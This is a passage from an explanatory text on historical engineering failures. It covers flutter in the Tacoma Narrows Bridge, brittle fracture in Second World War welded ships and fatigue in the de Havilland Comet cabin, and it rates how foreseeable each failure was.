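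3. If the vortex has passed the middle of the deck by then, it pulls up on the rising leeward edge and adds more energy. If it is still on the windward half, it pulls against the motion and takes energy out.
4. Half a cycle later, another vortex does the same on the underside.

In a slow wind the vortices remain on the deck too long and take out more energy than they add, which damps the twisting. The gains and losses balance when a vortex crosses the deck in exactly one cycle. If B is the width of the deck and U the wind speed, the crossing takes 4B/U. Setting this equal to 1/f, where f is the number of twists per second, gives the critical wind speed

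U_c = 4fB.

A deck 12 metres wide that twists 0.23 times a second gains energy with every twist in any wind faster than about 11 metres per second, or 25 miles per hour.

A course note from MIT OpenCourseWare expresses the consequence in one equation. If θ is the angle of twist, b the damping in the structure and a the effect of the wind, which depends on wind speed, then

θ″ + (b − a)θ′ + ω²θ = 0,

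and the twisting follows θ = A e^((a − b)t/2) cos(ω′t − φ). When a is smaller than b, the exponent is negative and the motion dies away. When a is larger than b the damping has in effect become negative, and each swing is bigger than the last.

Wind-tunnel tests and film of the collapse provide good evidence for this account. In tests soon after the collapse, researchers measured the damping of a model deck and found that it changed from positive to negative at a critical wind speed. The film shows a vortex, made visible by concrete dust from the disintegrating roadway. The vortex passed the middle of the deck in less than one cycle, as it must to add energy to the twisting.

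Larsen's version works less well in strong winds. Green and Unruh added a low-pressure region that sits behind the windward girder and grows as the edge rises, and their revised model fits the damping measured in wind tunnels over a wider range of wind speeds. They used their own computer simulations to choose the relative strength of the model's two parts, so the good fit is weaker evidence than it would be if the model had nothing to adjust.

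### Why resonance is the wrong explanation

Many physics textbooks give a simpler account, in which resonance destroyed the bridge. In a steady wind, vortices break away from alternating sides of a blunt object at regular intervals, even if the object stays still. Each vortex pushes on the object. If the pushes match a bridge's natural frequency, the bridge resonates, and its motion grows like that of a swing pushed at the right moments.

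The frequency of this shedding is

f = SU / d,

where d is the depth of the object facing the wind and S is a constant that depends on its shape, about 0.11 for the Tacoma deck. A wind of 42 miles per hour is 18.8 metres per second, and girders 8 feet deep are 2.44 metres deep, so

f = 0.11 × 18.8 / 2.44 ≈ 0.85 per second.

Published accounts usually round the rate of vortex shedding to 1 pair per second. The deck was twisting 0.2 to 0.23 times a second, so the air shed about four pairs of vortices during each twist, and their pushes would have mostly cancelled out. The wind would have had to drop to about 11 miles per hour for the two frequencies to match.

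In *Resonance, Tacoma Narrows bridge failure, and undergraduate physics textbooks* (1991), written for physics teachers, Billah and Scanlan argued against resonance as the explanation for the collapse. They described the twisting as self-excited, meaning that the deck's own motion produced the forces that sustained it. One of their arguments holds regardless of the exact shedding frequency, because resonance is strongest at one wind speed and weaker on either side of it, while the amplification at Tacoma keeps increasing as the wind gets stronger, as AIP's *The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapse* explains.

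Resonance with shed vortices may still explain the earlier vertical motion, which at 0.6 cycles per second was much closer to the shedding frequency than the twisting was. Once a structure moves enough, its motion can also cause vortices to shed at the structure's own frequency, an effect known as lock-in. This kind of vibration tends to stop growing once it reaches a certain size, which fits a deck that bounced for months without serious damage. The textbook account applies this plausible cause of the vertical motion to the twisting.

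### The 1941 investigation and the dispute about the trigger

The federal government appointed the engineers Othmar Ammann, Theodore von Kármán and Glenn Woodruff to investigate. Their report, *The Failure of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge* (1941), appeared less than five months after the collapse. They found that the bridge could safely resist every steady force that designers usually considered, including wind, and that it failed because it was extraordinarily flexible and could absorb little energy from moving forces. At higher wind speeds, according to the report, the twisting tended to grow once it had started. The engineers also doubted that stays or similar additions could have made up for so much flexibility.

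Their report was less clear about the vertical motion, which they attributed to turbulence. The Washington State transportation department's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge history* reports their general verdict as "random action of turbulent wind". Readers looking for a rhythmic force could easily read one into those words. Ammann was also in an awkward position because he and Moisseiff had designed the Bronx-Whitestone Bridge using the same theory. The board did not explicitly blame Moisseiff, though its technical findings were critical of his design.

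The board found that a metal band on the north cable, to which the mid-span ties were attached, had slipped, and that this had probably set off the twisting. The ties held the deck and cable together at mid-span, which made it harder for the two halves of the deck to twist in opposite directions. The bridge lost that restraint when the band slipped. This would help explain why the bridge had previously withstood winds above 25 miles per hour without twisting, even though the simple formula for flutter gives that as the critical speed.

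Other researchers look for the trigger in the structure. The mathematician P. J. McKenna objected that the usual flutter theory describes small twisting motions, which nobody saw, rather than the large vertical motion that suddenly turned into large twisting. In his models, the hangers go slack when the deck rises, or the deck tilts too far for the usual approximations to hold, and the bridge can then jump from one kind of motion to another. Green and Unruh answered that Farquharson had seen no slack hangers. They also pointed out that every suspension bridge has such non-linear behaviour, yet most stay stable in winds stronger than the one at Tacoma. McKenna also assumed a regular driving force in his models without explaining its source.

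Gianni Arioli and Filippo Gazzola proposed a more elaborate structural account in *Torsional instability in suspension bridges* (2015). In their equations, vertical motion above a certain threshold passes energy into twisting, even without wind. This could explain the sudden change at 10 o'clock, but not how the bridge got its energy, since the calculation has to begin with the deck already moving. In 2008 another group suggested an interaction between buckling under wind pressure and resonance with gusts, but left the comparison with real bridges to later work.

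Song, Kim and colleagues (2022) made the most ambitious attempt to settle the matter in *Vertical and torsional vibrations before the collapse of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge*. They simulated the air in three dimensions and coupled it to Arioli and Gazzola's equations for the structure. Earlier studies had imposed an initial motion on the deck, but they started with a motionless bridge in a steady wind. The deck first moved up and down, in step with the shed vortices. After that motion levelled off, a twist appeared and grew exponentially, and its wavelength and frequency closely matched the records from 1940. The critical speed was between 3.56fB and 4fB, close to Larsen's figure.

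The simulated bridge had no mid-span tie that could slip, so a flexible deck can evidently start twisting without a slipping tie, but this does not show that the real bridge did. Song and colleagues also left out the structure's natural damping, an omission that makes flutter easier to start, and made the air much more viscous than real air to keep the computation manageable. They argue that the added viscosity matters little because the air separates at the girder's sharp edge whatever its viscosity.

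A more recent study from Tongji University in Shanghai, *Experimental and Computational Analysis of Large-Amplitude Flutter in the Tacoma Narrows Bridge* (2025), used wind-tunnel models, including one of the complete bridge at 1:110 scale. In these tests, the damping was negative for small twists but rose to zero as the twists got larger, so the motion settled at a size that depended on the wind speed. This fits the film better than endless exponential growth, because the real deck twisted for about an hour before it fell. The study also found that the hangers a quarter of the way along the span would break first. It did not try to identify the trigger, which its introduction describes as still under debate.

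### What earlier bridges and aircraft had shown

Wind had been wrecking suspension bridges for over a century. A storm in 1836 broke a span of the Chain Pier at Brighton, England, and an army engineer, William Reid, drew the deck twisting before it gave way. Gales damaged the deck of Thomas Telford's bridge over the Menai Strait in Wales in 1826, 1836 and 1839. The Wheeling Bridge over the Ohio River, with a span of more than 1,000 feet, fell in a storm in 1854. A local newspaper described it writhing and twisting as it fell. Wind also destroyed the Lewiston-Queenston and Niagara Clifton bridges near Niagara Falls. According to STRUCTURE's account of the design, engineers had documented the American failures well in the literature of the day.

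John Roebling, who designed the Brooklyn Bridge, responded to such failures with heavier decks, deep trusses and diagonal stays. Later designers made bridges much less stiff as deflection theory showed how little stiffness they needed to carry traffic. The Williamsburg Bridge of 1903 had trusses 40 feet deep, the Manhattan Bridge of 1909 had trusses 25 feet deep, and the Bronx-Whitestone Bridge of 1939 had girders 11 feet deep. Designers relying on the theory had no reason to notice that the trusses had also been protecting bridges from the wind.

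Aircraft engineers knew about flutter too. Scanlan (2002), in *Observations on Low-Speed Aeroelasticity*, recalls that it shook the wings and tails of aircraft in the First World War. Researchers in Britain and Germany worked on its theory in the 1920s, and by the mid-to-late 1930s they could calculate it for thin wings. In 1932 the engineer J. P. Den Hartog explained why power lines coated with sleet gallop in a steady wind. This is another case of negative damping, in an object much less streamlined than a wing.

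A bridge designer who used the wing theory would still have got the wrong answer. Friedrich Bleich tried it after the collapse, and Scanlan considers it clearly misapplied, because air flows smoothly over a wing but separates from the edge of a blunt deck. Reliable calculations for bridges became possible only after Scanlan and his students made measurements around 1970. But in 1938, testing a model in a wind tunnel would have shown a designer the effect without any need to calculate it.

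Tacoma Narrows belongs at degree 3 on the five-step scale, meaning that the designers knew of the failure mechanism but judged that it did not apply. The 1941 board wrote almost exactly this when it reported that no one had realised that forces which had destroyed much lighter and shorter bridges would also affect one as large as Tacoma. One could argue for degree 2 because the designers knew that old bridges had blown down but had never read about flutter in aircraft or power lines. One could argue for degree 1 only by describing the mechanism very narrowly, for example as twisting flutter of an H-shaped deck in separated flow. The designers did not need that much detail, because knowing that wind could shake a light, flexible deck to pieces would have been enough reason to test a model or keep the trusses.

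The mechanism was therefore unforeseen only in the broad sense. The bridge also counts as first-generation, even though suspension bridges were an old technology, because long spans with shallow plate girders had entered service only in 1939. Other classifications are vaguer. The Bridge Failure Database's *Tacoma Narrows suspension bridge* gives the cause as "Limited knowledge", which would fit any of the first three degrees. Griggs calls the forces unforeseen, but in the same article presents the case as an example of engineers ignoring or forgetting old lessons.

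Ammann took the gentler view that neither theory nor experience is an adequate guide to the problems raised by a structure of unprecedented size. He was right about theory, but his board concluded that engineers already knew enough to build a safe suspension bridge of any feasible span, and much of that knowledge came from experience with bridges that had blown down.

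## Brittle fracture in welded ships of the Second World War

Riveted seams tended to stop cracks, and so seem to have protected ships by accident, much as deep trusses had protected suspension bridges from the wind. During the Second World War, American yards largely replaced riveting with welding to build merchant ships faster. Hulls then began to crack in cold weather, and a few broke in half. They failed by brittle fracture, in which a crack runs quickly through metal that has hardly stretched.

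### From rivets to welds

In a riveted hull, rivets hold separate steel plates together. Welding melts the edges of two plates and fills the joint with molten steel, so they become one piece. It saved the work of drilling and riveting, and it let yards build large sections of a ship separately and then join them. Kiel University's *The Liberty Ships* estimates that a yard could build a Liberty ship, the standard wartime cargo vessel, in about 50 days, less than a fifth of the time traditional methods needed. *In defense of Henry J. Kaiser's WWII ship quality* (Cushing, 2016), which defends one of the main builders, concedes that many of the welders were new to the trade.

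The welded hulls were also continuous, so a crack could cross a weld and carry on around the hull. In a riveted ship, a crack usually stopped at the edge of a plate because the next plate was a separate piece of steel. The lecture transcript *Liberty ships and SS Schenectady / SS Manhattan brittle fracture* treats the wartime fleet as the standard example of this difference. Almen (1953), in *Brittle Structural Failures With Emphasis on Welded Ships*, argued that the loss of riveting had eliminated the designers' whole margin of safety.

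### The *Schenectady*

The *Schenectady*, 152 metres long, was the Kaiser Company's first all-welded tanker. On 16 January 1943, a few days after its sea trials, it lay at the builder's dock in Portland, Oregon. The water was still and the wind light. The water was about 4°C and the air about −3°C.

At 11 o'clock that night the ship broke in two with a noise people heard a mile away. According to *Schenectady T2 tanker*, a case history from the British welding institute TWI, the fracture went through the deck, the sides and the internal bulkheads, but the bottom plating held. The hull hinged on this plating and its middle rose out of the water, which kept it from flooding.

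Investigators calculated that the deck had broken at a stress of only 68 newtons per square millimetre, about a sixth of the tensile strength of at least 400 required for hull steel. The crack began at a defective weld where the design already concentrated the stress. In March a sister ship, the *Esso Manhattan*, broke in two off New York in very moderate seas, and the US Coast Guard asked for a board of investigation.

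### How a tough steel turns brittle

Steel under too much load can yield, which means that layers of atoms slide past each other and the metal stretches, or it can cleave, which means that the layers pull apart and the metal cracks. As steel gets colder, yielding takes more stress, while the stress needed for cleavage changes much less. Below a certain temperature, the steel therefore cracks before it has yielded much. The change happens over a range of temperatures, but engineers usually call one point in that range the transition temperature.

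A notch makes cleavage more likely. If a plate carries a stress σ, the stress at the tip of a notch of depth d and tip radius r is roughly

σ_max = σ(1 + 2√(d/r)).

A notch 50 mm deep with a 2 mm radius multiplies the stress at its tip by 11. Increasing the radius to 50 mm reduces the factor to 3. A square hatch corner or a gap in a weld has much the same effect as a sharp notch.

Warm steel can withstand a notch because the metal at the notch's tip yields slightly, which relieves the stress. However, the surrounding metal stops the tip from contracting sideways as it stretches, so yielding takes more stress there than in a smooth bar, and notched steel turns brittle at a higher temperature than smooth steel. A plate can therefore pass an ordinary stretching test and still snap in a ship. *Investigation of Fractured Steel Plates Removed from Welded Ships* (Williams and Ellinger, 1949) describes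 an anchor that broke when a lifeboat used it in a storm. Smooth bars of its steel stretched by half their length before breaking, but notched bars broke at room temperature with almost no resistance.

Engineers measure this behaviour with the Charpy test, in which a swinging pendulum breaks a small notched bar. The energy the pendulum loses equals the energy the bar absorbs. Williams and Ellinger defined a plate's transition temperature as the one at which its bars absorbed 15 foot-pounds (20 joules), the minimum that the American boiler code accepted in such tests.

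Once a crack exists, it needs energy to grow. The stretched plate supplies this energy as it relaxes on either side of the crack. A crack of length 2a in a wide plate can run if

πσ²a / E ≥ G,

where E is the stiffness of the steel and G is the energy that each unit of new crack area absorbs. The left side increases with a, so a crack that is long enough can keep running without any increase in load.

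Suppose, for illustration, that a cold, brittle steel has a G of 8 kilojoules per square metre. At the stress in the *Schenectady*'s deck, a crack would have to be about 22 cm long to run. Near a corner that triples the stress, a crack of about 2 cm would be enough. A steel that absorbed ten times as much energy could tolerate a crack more than two metres long in the open deck.

### How many ships cracked

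The board of investigation published its final report in 1946. TWI gives the board's totals for ships built and ships with fractures, and Cushing gives the number of complete fractures and losses.

| | Ships | Share of ships built |
|---|---|---|
| Welded merchant ships built | 4,694 | |
| Ships with fractures | 970 | 20.7%, or 1 in 5 |
| Ships with a complete fracture of the main deck or bottom | 25 | 0.53%, or 1 in 188 |
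| Ships lost at sea | 8 | 0.17%, or 1 in 587 |

The structural failures killed 26 people. Some failures were more serious than small cracks but less serious than complete fractures. Williams and Ellinger count 132 major ship casualties between November 1942 and March 1946, along with more than 1,300 less serious ones. If these came from the same fleet, there were about 2.8 major casualties per hundred ships.

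Cushing calls the overall record impressively safe. That judgment is hard to dispute for deaths, given the dangers of wartime shipping, but the low rate of losses is weaker evidence that the hulls were sound. One ship in five cracked within a few years of being built, and how far a crack spread depended partly on luck, such as whether it ran into a tougher plate.

### Separating steel, welding and design

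Many people initially blamed the welding. In Britain, John Baker, head of engineering at Cambridge University, brought in the metallurgist Constance Tipper to find out why the ships were breaking. Cambridge University Engineering Department's *Constance Tipper* credits her with showing that the steel was at fault and that it changed from ductile to brittle below a critical temperature. A hull could easily get colder than that in the North Atlantic. A test for this kind of brittleness is named after her. It became standard after engineers grasped the full implications of her work in the 1950s.

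The American evidence came from pieces of fractured ship plate, which the Coast Guard had repairers send to the National Bureau of Standards from late 1943. There, Williams and Ellinger received steel from 60 ships. They could find where each fracture had begun because brittle cracks leave herringbone markings that point back to their source. This let them compare plates in which a fracture had started with plates in which one had stopped.

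Among plates less than three quarters of an inch thick, the average transition temperature was 44°C for those in which fractures had started and 12°C for those in which they had stopped. In Charpy tests at the temperature of the accident, the plates that had stopped a crack absorbed about twice as much energy as those in which one had started. The differences were smaller in thicker plates. In one ship, a crack that started in a bad weld turned into the plate on one side and ran alongside the joint. The plate on the other side, which didn't break, absorbed almost twice as much energy as the one that did.

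Apart from one case in which an underwater explosion cracked the hull, every plate where a fracture started had a transition temperature of at least 21°C. The highest temperature at which a fracture was definitely known to have started was 13°C, so the steel was on the brittle side of its transition each time. Neither ordinary tensile strength nor any single chemical element distinguished the plates where fractures started from the others. Williams and Ellinger also found no sign of fatigue in the hull plates.

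These samples show that a plate's toughness affected whether a crack started in it or stopped there, which is stronger evidence than just finding poor steel in broken ships. Because all the samples came from cracked ships, they can't be used to estimate how common brittle steel was in the rest of the fleet.

Every fracture that Williams and Ellinger traced began at a notch, such as a hatch corner, a ladder opening or a faulty weld, so the steel was not the only cause. An official board attributed 25% of 2,504 fractures up to August 1945 to faulty workmanship, 20% to poor workmanship combined with inadequate design, and 55% to design alone, according to UNC Charlotte's case study. The proportions varied by type of ship. In T2 tankers, such as the *Schenectady*, half of the fractures began at welds away from any awkward design feature, according to TWI.

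These percentages have no entry for steel because they cover only the causes of the notches. In its 1946 conclusion, which Cushing quotes, the board named notches and notch-sensitive steel together as the cause. Tipper was right that welding as such did not make the steel brittle throughout the hull, but welding still mattered. It removed the breaks between plates, and bad welds were notches. It could also damage the steel nearby. Williams and Ellinger found that stray contact with a welding arc could reduce the energy a plate absorbed by as much as 55%, and flame-cutting an edge could reduce it by 48%.

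A weld shrinks as it cools, which leaves stresses locked into the hull. These stresses were a suspected cause of the failures, but the board concluded that they did not contribute materially.

### Crack arresters and rounded corners

In August 1943, after examining the *Esso Manhattan*, the National Bureau of Standards suggested adding something to the hull that would stop a crack. Shipyards began to cut a long slot in the deck or the upper side of a ship and cover it with a riveted strap. The strap carried load across the slot, but a crack running across the deck stopped there. This in effect put a riveted seam back into the welded hull. Shipyards could also round off the corners of hatches and other openings, which lowered the stress where cracks tended to start.

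Williams and Ellinger judged the straps very effective at limiting the spread of fractures. They inferred from this that the cracks must have spread mainly because each carried its own sharp notch through brittle steel. If hulls had been breaking because the first failure left too little steel to carry the load, a strap would not have saved them.

Cambridge University Engineering Department's *Fracture* says that design changes reduced the fracture rate in Liberty ships from about 30% to 5%. It calls the earlier fractures catastrophic, but most cannot have been, since only 25 ships in the whole fleet had a complete fracture of the deck or bottom. The drop may also overstate the benefit of the changes if the later ships had spent fewer winters at sea. The board credited structural corrections, better designs and better work in the yards, so it remains unclear how much of the improvement came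 from straps or rounded corners.

Ships already afloat kept their old steel. In December 1948 the tanker *Capitan* broke in two while under tow off the American coast, after the air temperature fell from 21°C to about 2°C in less than twelve hours. Williams and Meyerson (1949), in *Investigation of Fracture in the T1 Tanker Capitan*, traced the break to small old cracks in a side moulding that earlier bumps had bent. A covering letter from the Ship Structure Committee, the federal body that oversaw the research, described riveted straps as "only a defensive solution". The lasting remedy was tougher steel, and TWI reports that the classification society Lloyd's Register changed its rules in 1957.

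### What engineers knew before the war

Steel structures suffered brittle failures decades before large welded ships were built. *A Critical Survey of Brittle Fracture in Carbon Plate Steel Structures* (Shank, 1953) reviewed failures on land, and Boyd notes that the earliest of them dated from 1886. Engineers had been measuring toughness with the Charpy test since around 1900, according to the lectures in *WWII Welded Merchant Vessel Structural Failures (Fleet-Wide)*. By 1932, a paper had shown that heat treatment and bending could change how structural steel behaved in notched tests.

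Earlier failures of welded bridges had also been a warning. Belgian engineers built many welded bridges in the 1930s, and one over the Albert Canal near Hasselt collapsed in March 1938. At least three more fractured badly in 1940. Bridge Owners' Forum's *Bridge Failure Database* attributes the Hasselt collapse to "new high yield strength, but brittle steel" and classes its cause as limited knowledge, as it does for Tacoma Narrows. Shank's cases show that such fractures had happened many times before, although Newnham College's *Constance Tipper (NC 1912)* says that only one had been seen, in a bridge.

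Little of this knowledge affected how shipbuilders bought steel. The rules required a stretching test and a bending test, neither of which used a notched sample. Steel of the *Schenectady*'s quality had proved acceptable in riveted ships, so past experience seemed to support using it. The Ship Structure Committee's letter about the *Capitan* says that when the builders bought its steel, notch sensitivity was not "recognized as an important factor in the quality of the steel".

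The case best fits degree 2 on the five-step scale, because metallurgists knew about notch brittleness but the people who designed the ships and specified the steel apparently did not. Some of them may have read about the Belgian bridges and thought that ships were different, which would be degree 3. In either case, the mechanism was unforeseen in the broad sense.

A designer could round a hatch corner or ask for a notched test without calculating which crack would run in which plate. Nobody could yet do that calculation, which is the argument for degree 1. In May 1943, four months after the *Schenectady* broke, the National Bureau of Standards told the Coast Guard that most hot-rolled steels were notch-sensitive at low temperatures, and recommended smoother shapes and better welding. It could hardly have answered so quickly if the science had been new. The same fracture in a ship designed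 after that report would be degree 4 or 5.

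## The de Havilland Comet crashes of 1954

The Comet, made by the British company de Havilland, was the first jet airliner to carry passengers. In 1954 two Comets broke up over the Mediterranean within three months, killing 56 people. Investigators attributed the first crash to metal fatigue, which engineers had studied for over a century, and thought the second probably had the same cause. Unlike the wartime shipbuilders, who accepted steel without testing a notched sample, de Havilland had tested the cabin well beyond the legal requirement, but one of the tests misled the company.

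### One load cycle per flight

Metal that can hold a heavy steady load may break under a much lighter load applied repeatedly. A tiny crack starts where the stress is high, often at the edge of a hole or at a flaw, and each new load opens it and makes it slightly longer. Eventually the crack is long enough to spread through the rest of the metal all at once, as cracks did in the welded ships.

Three expert assessors summarised what engineers knew about fatigue in an appendix to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955). The closer the stress is to the level that would break the metal at once, the fewer loads it takes to cause failure. Steel can bear a low enough repeated load indefinitely, but most aluminium alloys cannot. Identical parts also vary in how long they last, an effect called scatter. At high stress,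 the longest-lived part may survive at least nine times as many loads as the shortest-lived.

Most engineers knew fatigue from engine components and similar parts, which work at low stress and survive many thousands or millions of load cycles. Almost nobody designed parts to work at high stress for a short life, so failures after a few thousand cycles were rare and harder to recognise.

The Comet cruised above 35,000 feet, about twice as high as other airliners of the time. Pumps kept the cabin air dense enough to breathe, so at maximum altitude the pressure inside was 8.25 pounds per square inch (psi) higher than outside, a difference about 50% greater than in other airliners. The skin stretched as the aircraft climbed and relaxed as it came down, so each flight put one large load on the cabin, however long the flight lasted.

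A cabin is a pressure vessel, and the formula for a boiler shell gives a rough figure for the stress in its skin. Atkinson, Winkworth and Norris (1962), in *Behaviour of Skin Fatigue Cracks at the Corners of Windows*, give the diameter as 10 feet 3 inches and the thickness of the skin beside the windows as 0.036 inches. Ignoring the stiffeners inside the skin,

σ = pr / t = 8.25 × 61.5 / 0.036 ≈ 14,000 psi.

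The skin alloy broke at about 65,000 psi, well above the stress in most of the skin. But metal beside an opening also has to carry the load that the missing metal would have carried, so the stress near the corner of a window was two to three times the stress elsewhere.

Engineers worried more about fatigue in wings than in cabins. Gusts bend a wing many times in a single flight, and around 1950 the wings of some transport aircraft had failed unexpectedly early, so makers began to test wings with repeated loads. A cabin seemed much less likely to suffer from fatigue because it is pressurised only once per flight, or about a thousand times in 3,000 hours of three-hour flights.

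### Elba, Naples and the return to service

On 10 January 1954 the Comet G-ALYP left Rome for London. Less than two years earlier, it had flown the world's first scheduled jet passenger service. About 20 minutes after take-off, as the aircraft approached 27,000 feet, a radio message from its crew broke off mid-sentence. The aircraft fell into the sea off Elba, partly in flames, and all 35 people on board died. BOAC, the British state airline, stopped its Comet services.

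A committee of engineers from BOAC, de Havilland and the Air Registration Board, which set safety standards for British airliners, then considered possible causes: fire, failure of the controls, violent gusts, vibration of the control surfaces, weak window panels and fatigue in the wing. They thought fire was the most likely cause and had no reason to suspect the main structure of the cabin. De Havilland's designers also ruled out cabin fatigue because a test section had survived 18,000 pressurisations.

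BOAC had its Comets modified to guard against the suspected dangers. Lord Brabazon, who chaired the Air Registration Board, told the minister that the changes would cover "every possibility that imagination has suggested". The Air Safety Board, a separate advisory body, admitted that nobody had found the cause but saw no justification for special restrictions. Comets began carrying passengers again on 23 March, while the front of the wrecked cabin was still on the seabed.

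Sixteen days later, on 8 April, G-ALYY left Rome for Cairo on charter to South African Airways. It broke up near Naples towards the end of its climb to 35,000 feet, and all 21 people on board died. BOAC grounded the fleet at once, and within days the government withdrew the Comet's certificate of airworthiness.

The engineers had in effect assigned zero probability to every danger missing from their list, even though an aircraft had just broken up for a reason they could not identify. A pressure test on 15 February had also given false reassurance. G-ALYY's cabin had withstood 11 psi, a third above its working pressure. This showed that no crack was yet long enough to spread rapidly at that pressure, but it did not show how soon one would reach that length.

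### The tank test at Farnborough

The government gave the investigation to Arnold Hall, director of the Royal Aircraft Establishment, a state research centre at Farnborough. Both aircraft had broken up late in their climb, and the modifications made after Elba seemed to rule out many causes. On 18 April Hall decided to repeatedly load a complete cabin, as one of several lines of inquiry.

His team used G-ALYU, a Comet that had already made 1,230 pressurised flights. They built a tank around the cabin and filled both with water, so that the weight of the water inside did not strain the skin. Then they pumped more water into the cabin until the pressure difference matched the one in flight. A burst with air inside would have been as violent as a 500-pound bomb, but water hardly compresses, so a burst would be mild and leave the evidence in place.

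Jacks bent the wings to imitate gusts. Time's *The Fate of Yoke Peter* reports that the team could subject the aircraft to the fatigue loads of a three-hour flight in five minutes. After every thousand or so simulated flights, they raised the pressure to 11 psi as a proving test.

The cabin split after about 1,830 simulated flights. The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation report gives the total, including flights in service, as 3,060 in its text and 3,057 in captions to its photographs. *Milestone Case Histories in Aircraft Structural Integrity* (Wanhill, Molent and Barter, 2016) gives 1,231 flights in service and 1,825 in the tank, a total of 3,056. The figure of 3,060 is probably rounded, and the differences are too small to matter.

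The split began at a lower corner of the forward escape hatch window on the left side. It happened during a proving test, but the court thought a few more loads at ordinary pressure would have had much the same result. Algae in the water had stained part of the broken edge, so the crack must have been open for several loads before the final split.

After repairs, the team attached strain gauges, which measure how far metal stretches, near the corners of the openings. From the readings, they estimated a stress of 43,000 psi at the edge of the skin, two thirds of the alloy's breaking strength. De Havilland had used 28,000 psi, an average over two or three inches of skin. The assessors pointed out that both figures could be right, since one was a peak and the other an average. But fatigue cracks start near the peak, so the average was the wrong figure for predicting them.

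The tank test alone could not explain the crashes, because the test fuselage failed after 3,060 simulated flights, while the Elba aircraft had made only 1,290 pressurised flights and the Naples aircraft 900. Percy Walker, who headed the structures department at Farnborough, gave two reasons for the difference. The test left out vibration and the loads of take-off and landing, so its 3,060 flights might equal about 2,500 in service. The longest of the three lives was also only about three times the shortest, which was well within the normal scatter.

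Walter Tye, the Air Registration Board's chief technical officer, was not entirely satisfied with fatigue as the explanation. He thought it improbable that two aircraft would fail at around 1,000 flights if 3,000 was a fair average life. His objection was reasonable, but nobody could tell from one test whether G-ALYU was an average aircraft or an unusually strong one. Tye could not suggest another cause, and he accepted that fatigue was the most probable one if investigators had eliminated all the others.

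The wreckage from Elba provided more conclusive evidence that the cabin had failed first, because scratches and paint on the wings showed that pieces of the cabin had hit them while the wings were still attached. In August an Italian fishing boat recovered a piece of the cabin roof containing the earliest fracture, and experts found signs of fatigue at the edge of a bolt hole in it.

### The square windows

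The Comet's passenger windows had rounded corners, although a common account of the crashes blames square windows. *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety*, a post by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, lists that account among the misconceptions about the aircraft. According to Atkinson and his co-authors, the windows were 16.6 inches wide and 14 inches high, with a corner radius of 3 inches. The escape hatches had a corner radius of 4 inches.

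The Elba aircraft also first fractured away from the passenger windows, in the roof beside an opening for the aerial of a radio direction finder. The fracture probably started at a bolt hole near the opening's rear right corner. The opposite corner had a small crack from manufacture, with a hole drilled at each end to stop it from spreading, but no witness could identify any fatigue there.

In a later test, Atkinson and colleagues pressurised another Comet, G-ALYR, until it had undergone a combined total of 11,319 flights and test loads. Sixteen fatigue cracks appeared at the corners of windows and escape hatches, all starting at rivet holes rather than at the edges of the openings. The stress at the outer row of rivets was only about 20,000 psi, perhaps half the stress at the edge of the opening, but a sharp-edged rivet hole might triple it locally. The rivets attached a reinforcing frame,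 so the reinforcement had weakened the skin where the cracks began.

Withey (1997), in *Fatigue Failure of the De-Havilland Comet-I*, used later methods to estimate the size of the defect that started the crack in the Elba aircraft at about a tenth of a millimetre across. Inspectors would have had little chance of catching the crack as it grew, because about 90% of a crack's life had passed by the time it was a quarter of an inch long, according to Atkinson and colleagues.

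The popular account is still partly right, because the shape of the openings did matter. The average stress at the corners of the windows was about 20% higher than at the more rounded corners of the escape hatches, and in G-ALYR the windows near the wing cracked first. The US Federal Aviation Administration's case history *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1* attributes the high stress to "squarish" windows. But rounder windows alone would not have saved the Elba aircraft, because its fatal crack began in the roof. The court blamed high stress around all the cabin's openings, which left too little margin for the rivet holes and small flaws that any aircraft has.

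### Why the maker's own test lasted so long

During design, de Havilland built a 26-foot section of the front of the cabin for testing. The company pressurised it about 30 times to between one and two times the working pressure, and another 2,000 times to slightly above the working pressure. In July 1953, as regulators began to take an interest in cabin fatigue, the company applied about 16,000 more loads at working pressure to the same section.

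The section had withstood about 18,000 loads by September, when a fatigue crack at the corner of a window ended the test. The company expected each Comet to make about 10,000 flights in its life, and none had yet made more than about 800. The result seemed to prove the cabin safe by a wide margin.

The section had lasted so long partly because the earlier tests at double pressure had permanently stretched the metal at the window corners, which protected it against later loads. The estimated peak stress of 43,000 psi at working pressure can be used to show roughly how this happened. Suppose, for illustration, that the alloy yields at 50,000 psi and then stretches without carrying any more stress.

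1. Doubling the pressure would raise the stress at the corner to 86,000 psi if the metal stayed elastic. It instead yields at 50,000 psi and stretches permanently.
2. When the pressure drops to zero, the surrounding skin springs back to its old size and squeezes the stretched metal. The stress at the corner falls by the full 86,000 psi, from 50,000 psi of tension to 36,000 psi of compression.
3. Each later load at working pressure adds 43,000 psi of tension. The corner therefore goes from 36,000 psi of compression to only 7,000 psi of tension.

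In a new cabin that has never carried more than its working pressure, the stress at the same corner goes from zero to 43,000 psi of tension on every flight. The stress changes by the same amount in a cabin that has carried a higher pressure, but part of that change is in compression, which tends to hold a crack shut, so the load does much less damage there.

If the first load is k times the working load and is large enough to make the metal yield, the peak tension on later flights is

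σ_peak = σ_yield − (k − 1)σ_working.

With k = 2, this gives the 7,000 psi above. Aircraft in service had never been pressurized beyond 11 psi (k = 4/3), which gives about 36,000 psi. Their proving tests therefore gave them much less protection than the test section had received.

Hall suggested this explanation at the inquiry, and the court accepted that it accounted for at least part of the difference between the two tests. Kobayashi and Terada say in *Mid-air Explosion of Comet I over the Mediterranean Sea* that engineers did not correctly recognise the effect at the time. But Robert Harper, de Havilland's chief structural engineer, told the inquiry that he had known pre-loading might lengthen the section's life. He had thought this did not matter because 18,000 loads was far more than any Comet had flown, and the court considered his view reasonable given what engineers then knew.

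Two other features of the test may have misled the company. The test section had a stiff bulkhead at its open end, close to the windows, which could have raised or lowered the stress around them. De Havilland had also applied only pressure and did not simulate gusts. G-ALYR, also tested with pressure alone, withstood about twice as many loads before its first failure as G-ALYU, whose test included wing loads.

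De Havilland's test section lasted about six times as long as G-ALYU. If the missing loads account for a factor of two, the remaining factor of three comes from pre-loading, the bulkhead and ordinary scatter combined. Nobody can reliably divide that factor among these causes, because each kind of test used only one specimen.

### What de Havilland did not know

De Havilland knew about fatigue and knew that each flight put a load on the cabin. But the company believed, as did the Air Registration Board and other experts, that a cabin that survived twice its working pressure undamaged would not fail by fatigue in service. It designed the cabin to withstand two and a half times the working pressure, although the rules required only twice.

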